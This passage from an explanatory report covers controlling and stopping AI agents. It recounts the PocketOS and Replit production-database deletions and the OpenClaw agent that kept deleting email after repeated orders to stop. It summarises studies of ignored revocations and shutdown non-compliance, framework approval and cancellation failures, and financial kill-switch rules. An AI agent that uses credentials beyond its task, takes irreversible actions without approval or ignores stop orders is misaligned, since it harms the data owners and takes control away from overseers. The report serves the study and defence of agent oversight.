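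A token limited to the staging environment could not have deleted the production database. But Crane's token was for managing domains, and if those domains belonged to the live service, he would have needed a project token for production, where the database was. A token that could only change domains would have prevented the deletion, but the dashboard did not offer one.

Wang and colleagues tested restrictions of this general kind, including allowlists, scoped credentials and spending caps. Across the five models, harm occurred in 26 of 730 sessions. With the harmful action rewritten to get around the check, harm occurred in 98 of 352. The rewritten actions mostly got past checks on an action's form, such as a list of forbidden paths. A token without permission to delete should be harder to get around, because rewording the request does not change what the token permits, but the published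 totals do not separate results for these two kinds of restriction.

A short-lived token for each task would probably have prevented this loss as well. If Crane's token had expired an hour after he finished with the domains, it would no longer have worked when the agent found it. Expiry protects against tokens left over from earlier tasks, but it does little against an agent that misuses a token issued for its current task, since an hour is ample time for a nine-second deletion. It also doesn't help someone who needs to withdraw a live token at once.

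Keeping every token out of the agent's reach would also have prevented the deletion, but it is harder than deleting old files. Railway recommends that agents on a user's machine use its command-line program, which saves its login on that machine. Railway also offers a remote service, to which the user grants access in a browser. This service has a fixed set of tools and leaves no token file on disk. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target, so Abdelwahab's claim that this setup makes it impossible for an agent "to go rogue" is too strong. Having a separate service hold the credentials would give more protection.

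Delayed deletion would not have prevented the mistake, but it would have made it reversible. PocketOS noticed the loss almost immediately and could have undone the deletion on Friday afternoon instead of waiting until Monday. The delay is also an external control. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), a forum thread from August, Railway told a customer that nobody, including its own staff, could shorten the 48 hours, so an agent with an account token can't either. The delay can also confuse users. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, from the same month, meirelon saw that the volume was still listed and kept repeating a deletion that had already worked.

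The delay covers only the deletion of a volume. When muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help in May, in *Production Data Loss*, the reply was that the delay would apply if the volume had been deleted, but apparently not if it had been wiped. In another case, *Volume data loss*, the disk was intact but its tables were empty, so recovering the disk would not have helped. An agent with a database's password can do the same damage without deleting a volume. A delay like this also cannot recall confidential data that an agent has already sent to someone.

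Separate backups would also have limited the loss without preventing it. With a nightly copy stored elsewhere, PocketOS would have been missing at most a day of bookings that weekend instead of three months. Railway's *Backups* documentation still warned in December 2026 that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* says that only offsite copies survive the deletion of a volume or project, and suggests keeping them in a Railway storage bucket or with another provider. Another provider is safer against this kind of accident, because a token for the whole Railway account might also reach the bucket.

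### The Replit deletion

Nine months earlier, an agent made by Replit, whose service lets people build software by describing it, had deleted a production database belonging to SaaStr, the investor Jason Lemkin's business. *SNARE* (2026) cites an incident record that puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and, according to Wang and colleagues, had told the agent many times to change nothing without permission. Unlike the git rule at PocketOS, this rule covered the action, but the agent broke it.

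Replit's agent already had production credentials, so it did not have to search for a token. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, admitted that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and said this should never be possible (Fortune, 2025). He also promised a mode that would let users plan without risking their code.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the shared database was to blame. They built a project under a code freeze in which running the ordinary software tests would wipe the production records, and a second version in which the tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 sessions without it. Codex and Claude Code did better than average in the shared version and asked for permission, but each had only three attempts. The experiment shows that separating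 the databases removes the danger even when the model behaves unreliably. It does not show what Replit's agent did, because running the tests is a reconstruction of how the harm might have happened.

### Was this just poor security?

Many engineers would say that the agent is a distraction. Someone replied in sungkhum's thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, that anyone who doesn't leave a production key "in a random file like this guy did" should be fine. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) finds two missing barriers, neither specific to AI: the agent could read an overly broad token, and a single call could delete both the data and its backups. antjanlaban, who lost a database to the same command eleven days earlier, does not mention an agent.

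Every weakness in the PocketOS case would also have been dangerous with a careless employee or a thief in the agent's place, and the remedies are old. Experiments by Wang and colleagues also suggest fixing an agent's surroundings before changing its model. Differences between the incidents they rebuilt explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, while differences between the five models they tested explained 2%. Crane was already using what he considered the best model on sale. The choice of model would matter more across a wider range, since some older and weaker models repeated mistakes that the five did not, but choosing among current models is no substitute for a token with narrower permissions.

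When PocketOS's agent met a credential error, it searched unrelated files for another credential. A deployment script would have stopped and reported the error, so a forgotten token on the same disk would have done no harm until a person or an attacker found it. An employee might have found the token, but would probably have asked a colleague before using an unfamiliar token to delete a disk, giving someone a chance to object. The agent treated the error as an obstacle to its task and used the token without consulting anyone.

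This makes it harder to say what authority a company has given an agent. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to "a decision to give an artificial intelligence agent access to production code". By Crane's account, nobody knowingly made that decision. PocketOS gave the agent a task in staging, and the agent got access to production through a token in an unrelated file.

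## Stopping an agent: the OpenClaw inbox deletion and the problem of revocation

The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to intervene. Two months earlier, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had at least three minutes to stop an agent that was deleting her email. She saw what it was doing and told it to stop, but it carried on until she reached the computer it was running on.

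### What Yue reported

The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that people run on their own computers and connect to services such as email. Yue's copy ran on a Mac mini, and she messaged it from her phone. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, it had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, and she had come to trust it. She then gave it her real inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

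The agent began deleting anyway. A screenshot Yue posted shows it running commands on the mailbox. One command includes a comment about a "nuclear option", which was to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed its processes.

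Accounts of the damage differ. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that the agent "attempted to delete" emails, while the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* says hundreds were lost. The word "trash" in the agent's commands suggests that some messages may have gone to a folder she could recover them from.

### Two separate failures

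Yue blamed compaction, in which a harness summarises the older part of a long conversation. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that the emails an agent reads count towards the model's context limit, as do the user's messages. Yue's real inbox, unlike the small test inbox, was large enough to trigger compaction, and by her account the summary left out her instruction to wait.

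This explanation is plausible, and it makes the weeks of testing much less reassuring than they seemed. The agent had waited for approval on the test inbox, but only while the instruction was still in the model's context, so more tests on the same small inbox would not have revealed the problem. Yue called it a rookie mistake caused by complacency, which fits the earlier finding that people monitor an automated routine less well when its performance has been constant.

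Compaction is unlikely to explain why the agent kept going after 6:01, because it summarizes older material and her orders to stop were among the newest messages in the conversation. The harness may have held the orders until the agent finished its current run, or the model may have received them and requested more deletions anyway, and a user on a phone could not tell which had happened.

OpenClaw may also have had a working stop command that Yue did not use. According to Tom's Hardware, readers told her that a plain "stop" is hard-coded into the program. If they were right, it would have ended the run whatever the model produced, but she never sent the word on its own. Exact wording is a poor requirement for an emergency control because a frightened user types whatever comes to mind.

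Afterwards the agent apologised and added her rule to a memory file, which survives compaction. That is a reasonable fix for the first failure, but it doesn't ensure that the agent will obey an order to stop.

*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) later reported a similar result from a controlled test. Users approved a bank transfer in Agno, a toolkit for building agents, then withdrew the approval in a typed message that approved a different transfer. The original approval was still on file, and in all four such runs with each of three models, the first transfer went through before the software processed the new message.

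### The case for models that accept a stop

One remedy is to train models to stop when told to. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that under the draft a model must never resist correction or shutdown, and any breach of the code counts as a failure. The second rule addresses the worry that a model might go to dangerous lengths to finish a task. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said the company would take comments for six weeks and then use the code in training. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code is meant to guide models from 2027. The code describes how Microsoft wants its models to behave, so it is not yet evidence of how they will behave.

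This disposition is desirable because a model that understands "stop" can apply it to everything it is doing, while a rule enforced outside the model covers only the actions that somebody thought to restrict. Such a model can also finish the file it is moving, notify any helper agents and report what remains undone before it stops, none of which happens when a token is cancelled.

Current models obey refusals that reach them. Deng and colleagues tested three models on 100 customer-service cases each. They ran every case twice, with the user approving an action in one run and rejecting it in the other. The models carried out none of the 300 rejected actions, though with 100 cases per model, any one model's true rate of carrying out rejected actions could still be as high as 3.7%. The models erred toward caution, leaving seven of the 300 approved actions unfinished, in several cases because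 they asked for confirmation again.

But the message has to reach the model. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested five models on tasks in which someone withdrew the agent's permission, or changed a fact the permission depended on, during the work. The prompt stated the rule about authorisation. When a notice arrived in time, GPT, Fable and Sonnet made almost no unauthorised changes, while Qwen and Gemma made more. Without a notice, all five mostly finished the job without authority, even when they had a tool that would have revealed the change.

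Models have also not always complied with shutdown in tests (Fortune, 2026). Even a model's caution can be hard to rely on. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) describes a cancellation task in which Claude, in 20 of 100 runs, looked up the details and then replied without cancelling anything. Khan calls this behaviour useful, but "a disposition, not an enforced guarantee".

A cooperative model helps a great deal because it makes emergencies rarer and stops more cleanly. But the user also needs a stop mechanism in software outside the model, so that it works even when the model has lost the instruction, never received it or failed to follow it.

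### Do Approve, Reject and Cancel work?

The harness is the software closest to the language model. Many developers build their harness with a framework, a library of ready-made code that includes functions for approval, cancellation and time limits. Khan tested these functions in six widely used frameworks. The test programs contained no language model, so a failure could only come from the framework or the code around it.

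Khan's standard is what an ordinary user would expect. An action that needs approval should not happen before the decision, should never happen if rejected, and should happen once if approved. Nothing more should happen after the software reports that the run was cancelled or timed out. None of the six fully met this standard. In the table, "yes" means that the failure occurred in at least one tested configuration.

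| Framework | Action ran during the approval pause | Action ran after cancellation | Action ran after a reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | No approval step before actions | Yes | No, but the report came only after the action had finished |

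The failures during approval are the most serious because, in each one, the action finished before the software would accept an answer from the user. Even a supervisor who reacted instantly could not have prevented the action by clicking "reject". In both versions of LangGraph, an action completed before the pause could also happen again after the user approved.

These tests show that the failures are possible, but not how often they happen in practice. When Khan ran live models on unmodified frameworks, an action took effect before the decision in 215 of 1,200 runs. However, Khan had written those tasks so that the necessary conditions could arise, and they did not arise when the models ran a more natural set of customer-service tasks. Khan also found 13 public reports of repeated actions and failed cancellations, so users do encounter those two failures.

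Khan accepts that some of these behaviours may be deliberate and describes the problem as a mismatch between what the functions do and what their names and documentation imply. This is fair to the developers, who could object that they never promised more, but it doesn't help a user who clicked "reject" and assumed that the refund would not go out. The differences between frameworks suggest that better designs are feasible. OpenAI's framework, for example, refuses to set a time limit on a kind of tool that it could not interrupt.

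An agent can also fail to carry out actions that a user has approved. Deng and colleagues tested a later version of CrewAI with a feature that attaches a person's answer to a step in a workflow. All 672 rejections held, but 336 of the 672 approved actions never happened, although the software had recorded the approvals. After a repair to the way CrewAI resumed its work, all 672 went ahead. A lost approval can leave a job half done. If a user approves two cancellations and the agent makes only one, the user may reasonably believe that both are finished.

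Deng and colleagues also tested published workflows for n8n, a tool for automating business processes. In 59 of them, the approval step and the action it was supposed to control were clear enough to compare. Four of the 59, or about 7% (plausible range 3% to 16%), carried out the action after the user chose "reject". One sent a customer a reply, one queued a video for production, one published a social media post, and one recorded the rejected item as approved. All four contained an approval step, so an auditor who checked only that the step existed would have passed them.

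### Withdrawing authority step by step

If neither the model nor the harness is reliable, the remaining option is to revoke the agent's access at the services it uses. If OpenClaw had accessed the mailbox with its own token, Yue could in principle have cancelled that token from her phone, through the mail provider's account settings, but finding the right page might have taken longer than running to the Mac mini.

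Cancelling a token is only the first step. Suppose the company in the storage example decides at 6:00 pm to stop its agent, and an administrator cancels the token with the system that issued it. A service that checks every request with that system will refuse the agent's next one.

Other services may continue to accept the cancelled token. Some tokens carry a signature and an expiry time, which a service verifies without contacting the issuer. This check is fast and works when the issuer is offline, but it doesn't detect the cancellation. Some services do contact the issuer but then reuse the answer for several minutes.

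If a service can rely on information from before a revocation for up to t minutes, an agent that takes r actions a minute can take up to r × t actions after the revocation. For example, an agent that takes 20 actions a minute on a token with 30 minutes left can take up to 600 more actions.

| How the service checks the token | Longest delay | Actions after revocation, at 20 a minute |
|---|---|---|
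| Reads the expiry time, with 30 minutes left | 30 minutes | Up to 600 |
| Contacts the issuer every 5 minutes | 5 minutes | Up to 100 |
| Reads the expiry time, with 1 minute left | 1 minute | Up to 20 |
| Checks each action as it takes effect | None | 0 |

A supervisor who first spends three minutes typing messages, as Yue did, gives the agent time for another 60 actions. Counting actions can also understate the harm, since one command may delete hundreds of emails.

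The third step is to deal with work already in a queue. At 5:59 the agent may have sent the provider a request to delete an archive overnight. The provider checked the token when it accepted the job and may not check it again when it runs the job at midnight. If it doesn't, it will delete the archive even though the agent has stopped and its token is no longer valid.

Finally, the agent may have passed some of its authority to helper agents, as agents with large jobs often do. Each helper has its own token and may start helpers in turn. Cancelling the first token does not necessarily cancel the rest, and a helper with an hour left on its token could take another 1,200 actions at the same rate. To prevent this, the issuer needs to record which token came from which, so that cancelling one also cancels all those derived from it. A rule that no derived token may outlast its parent limits the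 damage if that record is incomplete.

### Checking authority at the moment of effect

The last row of the table requires a service to check authority at the last possible moment, which Santos-Grueiro calls commit-time authorization. An action "commits" when the system can no longer withhold it, such as when a database saves a change or a mail server sends a message. The service should check authority and commit the action in a single operation, so that nobody can withdraw permission between the check and the commit.

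Besides confirming that the token is still valid, the check requires a current approval for this exact action, so permission to change ticket 42 does not extend to ticket 99. The facts the approval depended on must still be true, any earlier step it required must be complete, and the branch of work making the request must not have been cancelled. Published security advisories for three agent products describe 17 cases, all since fixed, that this kind of check addresses. In 12 of them, the approval did not cover what the agent did. In the other five, the approval remained in force after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of an approved script.

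A single approval must meet all of these conditions. Suppose the administrator approves the deletion of the Harbour folder on Monday. On Tuesday someone adds a file, so the administrator approves the deletion again for the new contents, then withdraws that second approval. A check for a live approval would find Monday's, and a check for an approval that matches the folder's current contents would find Tuesday's. Software that runs the two checks separately would delete the folder, although no live approval covers its current contents.

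Santos-Grueiro tested the idea with agents that fixed bugs and then published the result. In 12 runs, the owner silently withdrew permission to publish to the live system. When the service checked only that its own files had not changed in the meantime, it accepted all 12 publications. When it also checked whether the agent still had permission, it accepted none. After 11 of 12 such refusals, the agents followed the fallback in their instructions and published to a test system, for which they had separate permission.

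In another of these experiments, which used approval flows built with LangChain, a popular framework, the added check blocked 28 changes that the unprotected version carried out without authority. The owner had withdrawn permission after the model's last turn but before the change took effect. The model produced no further output in that interval, so neither good judgement nor more training could have made it stop the change.

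Deng and colleagues found the same weakness when the facts changed instead of the permission. A user approved a transfer on condition that the account kept a certain reserve. Another payment then reduced the balance, but the transfer still went through in all four such runs with each model.

Compared with a simpler authorisation check, the extra check typically added less than a millisecond to operations that took about 50 milliseconds. Its main burdens are organisational. Someone has to list every fact on which an approval depends, and any fact left off the list goes unchecked. Every action also has to pass through a service that performs the check, and if the approval system is offline, that service will refuse legitimate work as well.

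### What counts as complete

A company that has cancelled a task, killed a process and revoked a token may still have work running. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, set out what each of these steps proves:

| Evidence | What it shows | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The service acknowledges a cancellation | It accepted or attempted the request | The underlying work and anything it started |
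| The agent's process has exited | One process has ended | Remote tasks, queued jobs and other credentials |
| The issuer has revoked the token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Derived tokens, remembered checks and work already accepted |

Zhu and Wang add that two common standards, MCP for connecting agents to tools and A2A for connecting agents to one another, treat cancellation as a request. A service can therefore send an accurate acknowledgement of a cancellation request and still finish the work.

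By their own definition, a revocation is complete when no job, token or message anywhere can still produce a new action that depends on the original grant of authority. The issuer first stops creating authority under the grant. Every service involved then blocks new actions that rely on it and accounts for those it accepted earlier. The services must also compare what they sent one another. Otherwise, one service might report an empty outgoing queue just before it sends a job, and the next might report an empty incoming queue just before the job arrives. Both reports would be true, but they would miss the job in transit.

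Shutting everything down would be simpler, but it could stop work that other people had authorised. Suppose a helper agent reads files for both the storage clean-up and an audit that the legal department ordered. When the company cancels the clean-up, the helper should continue the audit but not use the audit's permission to finish the clean-up's deletions. Zhu and Wang therefore require a record of which grant supports each piece of work, and a deliberate switch to another valid grant if the work is to continue.

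The procedure can end in three ways: complete, not complete, or impossible to determine. Silence from a service never counts as success, however long the wait. This rule is surely right, even if it seems strict, because an unreachable service may be the one still deleting files. It also means that a company may never be able to confirm that an agent has stopped if even one outside supplier offers no way to query, block or expire its jobs.

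Zhu and Wang tested the design on a small simulated system. When the software only cancelled the task, or only stopped issuing new authority, an action scheduled earlier still took effect. When it also set up a barrier at the service, the service refused the action. The tests checked the design's logic without involving real cloud providers, whose cooperation would be the hard part to secure.

### Proof that a stop took hold

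Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, ask what an operator would have to see before declaring an agent stopped. They consider agents that reach their tools through gateways, which are checkpoints that store a copy of each agent's permissions. A revocation passes through six stages:

1. The issuer records it.
2. The sending system queues a notice.
3. The receiving system acknowledges the notice.
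4. The receiving system stores the notice.
5. Every gateway applies it and confirms that it has done so.
6. No forbidden action takes effect during a set period of observation.

Many control panels could show a green tick at the third or fourth stage. To test how reliable such a tick is, Liu and colleagues built a system of 16 machines with eight gateways, four served by each of two receivers. They cut one receiver off from its four gateways. That receiver acknowledged and stored the revocation as usual, but its gateways never received it. Of 225 calls made after the revocation, 112 took effect. The result was identical in all 30 rounds, and in 30 more on a second set of machines.

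The share, almost exactly half, doesn't measure how often revocations fail in practice, because Liu and colleagues created the fault and 112 is the number of calls they had assigned to the four isolated gateways. The experiment does show that everything up to the fourth stage can look perfect while the revocation has no effect on half the system. An operator who sees only those stages cannot tell a complete revocation from a partial one.

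Liu and colleagues repeated the test with a live agent that chose its own next step. When the revocation reached the gateways, they blocked all 31 of the agent's later calls. When it did not, they let through 344 calls, 145 of which changed files or database records.

The fifth and sixth stages provide the missing evidence, but only for the gateways on the list and the period that someone watched. A forgotten gateway could still let the agent through. For the storage job, the equivalent would be to get confirmation from every service that accepts the agent's token and then check the provider's own deletion log for several minutes, without counting the agent's report that it has stopped as evidence.

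### What a stop cannot do

Stopping an agent prevents future actions, but it cannot recall a payment that has reached someone else's bank or make a recipient forget a confidential file. Zhu and Wang exclude such reversals from their definition and treat actions that took effect before the barrier as "historical facts".

Issuing a refund or restoring a folder can reverse some of an agent's actions, but doing so requires authority that a thorough revocation may have just removed. If a company cancels the only credential that can reach its storage account, it stops the deletions but also locks itself out of the recycle bin. Someone other than the agent therefore needs to have a separate credential for repairs before an emergency begins.

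Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also cause damage. If an agent moves money by taking it out of one account and then paying it into another, a stop between the two steps leaves the money in neither. The best solution is to design the transfer as a single operation that either happens completely or not at all, but an agent that works across several companies' systems often cannot do this. Khan's remedy for the failures in the six frameworks, a gate outside the agent that holds each action until someone decides, can block the second step but does not reverse the first.

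A cooperative model is useful here because it can identify a safe place to stop. The supervisor could ask the agent to halt at the next safe point and have the services cut off its access ten seconds later, whether or not it has replied. An agent taking 20 actions a minute would take about three more in that time. That delay is reasonable if the agent is halfway through a transfer, but if it is emptying a mailbox, the supervisor should cut off its access at once.

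## The market access rule: separate controls required by law

In 2010, when computers were already trading shares faster than people could follow, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. The rule requires brokers to check every order automatically before it reaches an exchange, and they may not leave those checks to the customer whose software sends the orders.

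### What the rule requires

Many brokers let customers such as hedge funds trade on an exchange under the broker's identification code. In the riskiest version, called "naked" access, the broker did not check orders before they reached the exchange. The broker was legally responsible for these trades but might not know about them until later, and some brokers took the customer's word that it had its own controls.

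The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) illustrates the danger with a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the program enters 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

The rule ended naked access. A broker must now set a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for its own trading, and its systems must reject orders that would exceed them. They must also reject orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. The broker must count orders when it sends them, before it knows which will result in trades. It may, for example, split a customer's $1 million limit into $200,000 at each of five exchanges. The customer can't transfer unused credit between exchanges, so the total stays within the limit even if the five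 checks don't share data.

These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker can buy the software from another company, but not from the customer or its affiliates, and only the broker's staff can adjust a limit during the day. The SEC reasoned that otherwise the customer "would be policing itself".

The rule separates the firm that runs the trading software from the firm that checks its orders, but a broker that trades with its own software does both. Protection then comes from automatic limits applied just before orders reach the exchange, backed by a yearly review and a certificate from the chief executive. Knight Capital, a large American broker, lacked those limits.

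### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight's order router, SMARS, received "parent" orders and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had filled each parent. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to Power Peg, a feature that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when a parent order was filled, without retesting the feature.

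In July 2012 Knight installed new code in SMARS to handle a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The code reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

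When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already filled. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, an average of almost 1,500 a second. Knight accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million.

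Soon after the market opened, senior staff saw the positions growing. But the monitoring screen generated no alerts, did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The unwanted positions were accumulating in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. At that morning's average rate, the account would have passed its limit in about a second.

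Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. An automatic cut-off would have stopped the orders even if no one understood the fault.

The SEC found that Knight had broken several parts of the rule:

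| Part of the rule | What was wrong at Knight |
|---|---|
| System of controls, 15c3-5(b) | No required second check of new code, no guidance on incidents, and an incomplete written description of the controls |
| Capital limits, (c)(1)(i) | No firm-wide limit that could stop orders |
| Mistaken orders, (c)(1)(ii) | No adequate check on orders leaving SMARS |
| Yearly review, (e)(1) | Reviews did not adequately consider that SMARS might malfunction |
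| Chief executive's certificate, (e)(2) | It stated that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied |

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The violations do not include a breach of the "direct and exclusive control" requirement. Knight controlled its own checks, but most of them examined orders before they reached SMARS, and the 212 incoming orders were fine. Knight needed a check on SMARS's output, such as comparing the orders leaving it with those entering it. A software agent can fail in the same way when someone approves a sensible plan and nothing checks the actions that follow.

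### The European kill switch

The European Union regulates trading software under MiFID II, its main law on securities markets. The detailed requirements are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6 (Regulatory Technical Standard 6). Article 12 requires a trading firm to have a "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its open orders on every exchange it uses. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order, which lets it stop one source without stopping the rest.

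The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, was asked whether this meant a single button for everything. Its *Kill functionality* (2017) says firms may combine switches and procedures, as long as a single decision can withdraw all orders immediately.

A kill switch of this kind would only partly have helped Knight, because cancelling open orders does not reverse completed trades, and a faulty router can send new orders a moment later. RTS 6 addresses the second problem by requiring an automatic throttle, which is close to what Knight needed. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must shut down until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

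RTS 6 also requires the trader in charge and a risk team that does not report to that trader to monitor trading in real time. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds. At Knight's average rate, about 7,400 trades could still have gone through before anyone saw a warning, so fast alerts can't replace automatic limits.

Exchanges provide another stop, outside the firm. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires them to be able to cancel a member's open orders, including when the member asks them to because its own systems can't. This resembles a storage provider's power to cut off an agent that its owner can't reach.

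### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

An accident at Citigroup in London on 2 May 2022 offers some evidence of how such controls perform. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of shares but typed the amount into the wrong field, creating an order to sell $444 billion across 349 stocks.

Citigroup's limits included "hard blocks", which a trader could not override, and "soft" warnings, which a trader could dismiss. A pop-up listed 711 messages of both kinds, but the trader could see only the first 18 lines without scrolling. The trader overrode all the soft warnings. A second pop-up showed the total value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

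| Stage | Value of orders |
|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | $444 billion |
| Left after two hard blocks | $196 billion |
| Sent to the trading algorithm after further blocks | $189 billion |
| Suspended by other controls during trading | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

Citigroup lost $48 million, and several European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes while its orders were executing.

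Only about 0.3% of the mistaken order was sold, partly because the algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the day and the trader cancelled the order after 14 minutes. The hard blocks immediately stopped more than half of the order, but the people assigned to monitor trading added almost no protection. One desk, covering for colleagues on leave, did not escalate any of 284 alerts. A second team's software filtered out all but eight of them. That team emailed the first desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

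Citigroup had also set its limits badly. The London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket of shares, although the equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013. London's limit on each stock order was $2 billion, which the FCA considered too high to be effective. Citigroup had raised another limit when markets became volatile at the start of the pandemic, and had not reviewed whether it was still suitable. Companies could easily make the same mistake with an agent's permissions by widening them for one urgent job and never narrowing them.

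The Knight and Citigroup cases are known because the firms' controls failed badly enough to bring fines. A limit that stops a mistake completely rarely produces a public report, so these cases can't show how often the controls succeed. A wider European review in 2024, prompted by a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, found that most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading. But ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that the firms' practices were "often divergent and not always robust".

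### Changes up to 2026

The briefing, published in February 2026, is non-binding guidance on applying the existing European rules. It says that a trader should not be able to override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm first reviews the limit. Traders also should not be able to evade the block by splitting an order. When software splits the order, ESMA recommends that firms compare the running total of child orders with the parent order, partly to catch loops in the algorithm like the one that caused Knight's losses.

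ESMA also holds that the rules on algorithmic trading apply whenever software chooses the price, timing or quantity of an order, even if a person authorises each one. Human approval therefore supplements the automatic limits and does not replace them. This is sensible, given how Citigroup's trader answered the pop-ups.

The main requirements of the US market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) have not changed. In June 2026 the SEC proposed repealing a different rule, which protects the best prices displayed on other exchanges. The proposal would amend Rule 15c3-5 only to conform to that repeal, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026). An SEC official cited in Gayed's *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (2026) said a decision was likely in the first quarter of 2027.

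### How far the model carries over to agents

Neither regulator wrote these rules for general-purpose software agents, so applying them to agents is mostly an analogy. Some firms now use generative AI and other advanced methods to produce trading signals, which conventional software then acts on, often without human intervention. ESMA comes closest to connecting the rules to agents by telling firms to consider the risks of such signals when they set their limits. The limits work the same way whether a person, a formula or a language model chose the trade.

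Some of an agent's actions can be limited in the same way. A bank can cap the payments an agent makes in a day, and a storage provider can suspend an agent after 20 deletions until an administrator re-enables it. A company whose agent spends money through five services could divide the agent's budget among them, as a broker can divide a customer's credit among exchanges. Such limits would stop a runaway agent early without anyone having to judge its reasons.

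Such controls would not protect the lease in the Harbour folder, because deleting the folder is a single action of ordinary size, and whether it does harm depends on context. An order to sell shares includes the price and quantity needed to apply a limit, but a request to delete a folder doesn't show whether the company still needs the documents inside.

Some trading harms also depend on context, and the rules mostly deal with them after the trade. Whether a series of trades is market manipulation can depend on the trader's intentions, so the SEC allows brokers to look for fraud and manipulation afterward. RTS 6 allows alerts about possible manipulation to arrive the next day. Even spotting duplicate orders takes some context, since a customer may repeat an order on purpose, so the SEC advises brokers to consider each customer's trading history.

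Reviewing an agent's actions the next day is useful if someone can still reverse them. Irreversible actions, such as emailing a confidential file, need a check beforehand by someone who understands the context.

An exception in the market access rule suggests who could control an agent's checks. A broker may, by written contract, assign certain checks, such as whether the final customer is barred from trading a particular share, to another registered broker that knows that customer better. It may not assign the credit and capital limits. Similarly, a company could have its legal department decide which folders may contain contracts and its storage provider enforce the cap on deletions, so that the agent controls neither check.

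The incentives are harder to copy. A broker is regulated and bears the immediate financial risk of its customers' orders, so it has a strong reason to limit them. Railway had much less at stake when it carried out the request that deleted PocketOS's database. A cloud provider might need a contractual or legal duty to take as much care as a broker. Even with their own money at risk, Knight and Citigroup omitted important limits or set them too loosely.

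## Execution brokers: designs that keep approval and credentials outside the agent

Several designs published in 2026 put an execution broker between a software agent and the systems it acts on. The broker is a service outside the agent that holds the credentials and carries out only authorised actions. The agent can request any action but can't carry it out itself. Similarly, a stockbroker can refuse a customer's order because the order has to pass through the stockbroker's systems to reach the exchange.

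### One refund, step by step

Suppose an online furniture shop uses an agent to answer its customers. One of them writes that her sofa arrived damaged, and the agent concludes that she should get her €4,000 back. In an ordinary setup, the harness has a token for the shop's payment provider and sends the refund. With an execution broker, the refund takes six steps:

1. The agent submits a proposal to refund €4,000 for order 1182 to the card that paid for it.
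2. A policy engine, which is ordinary software, applies the shop's rules. It allows refunds up to €200, refuses any that exceed the original payment, and holds the rest for a person.
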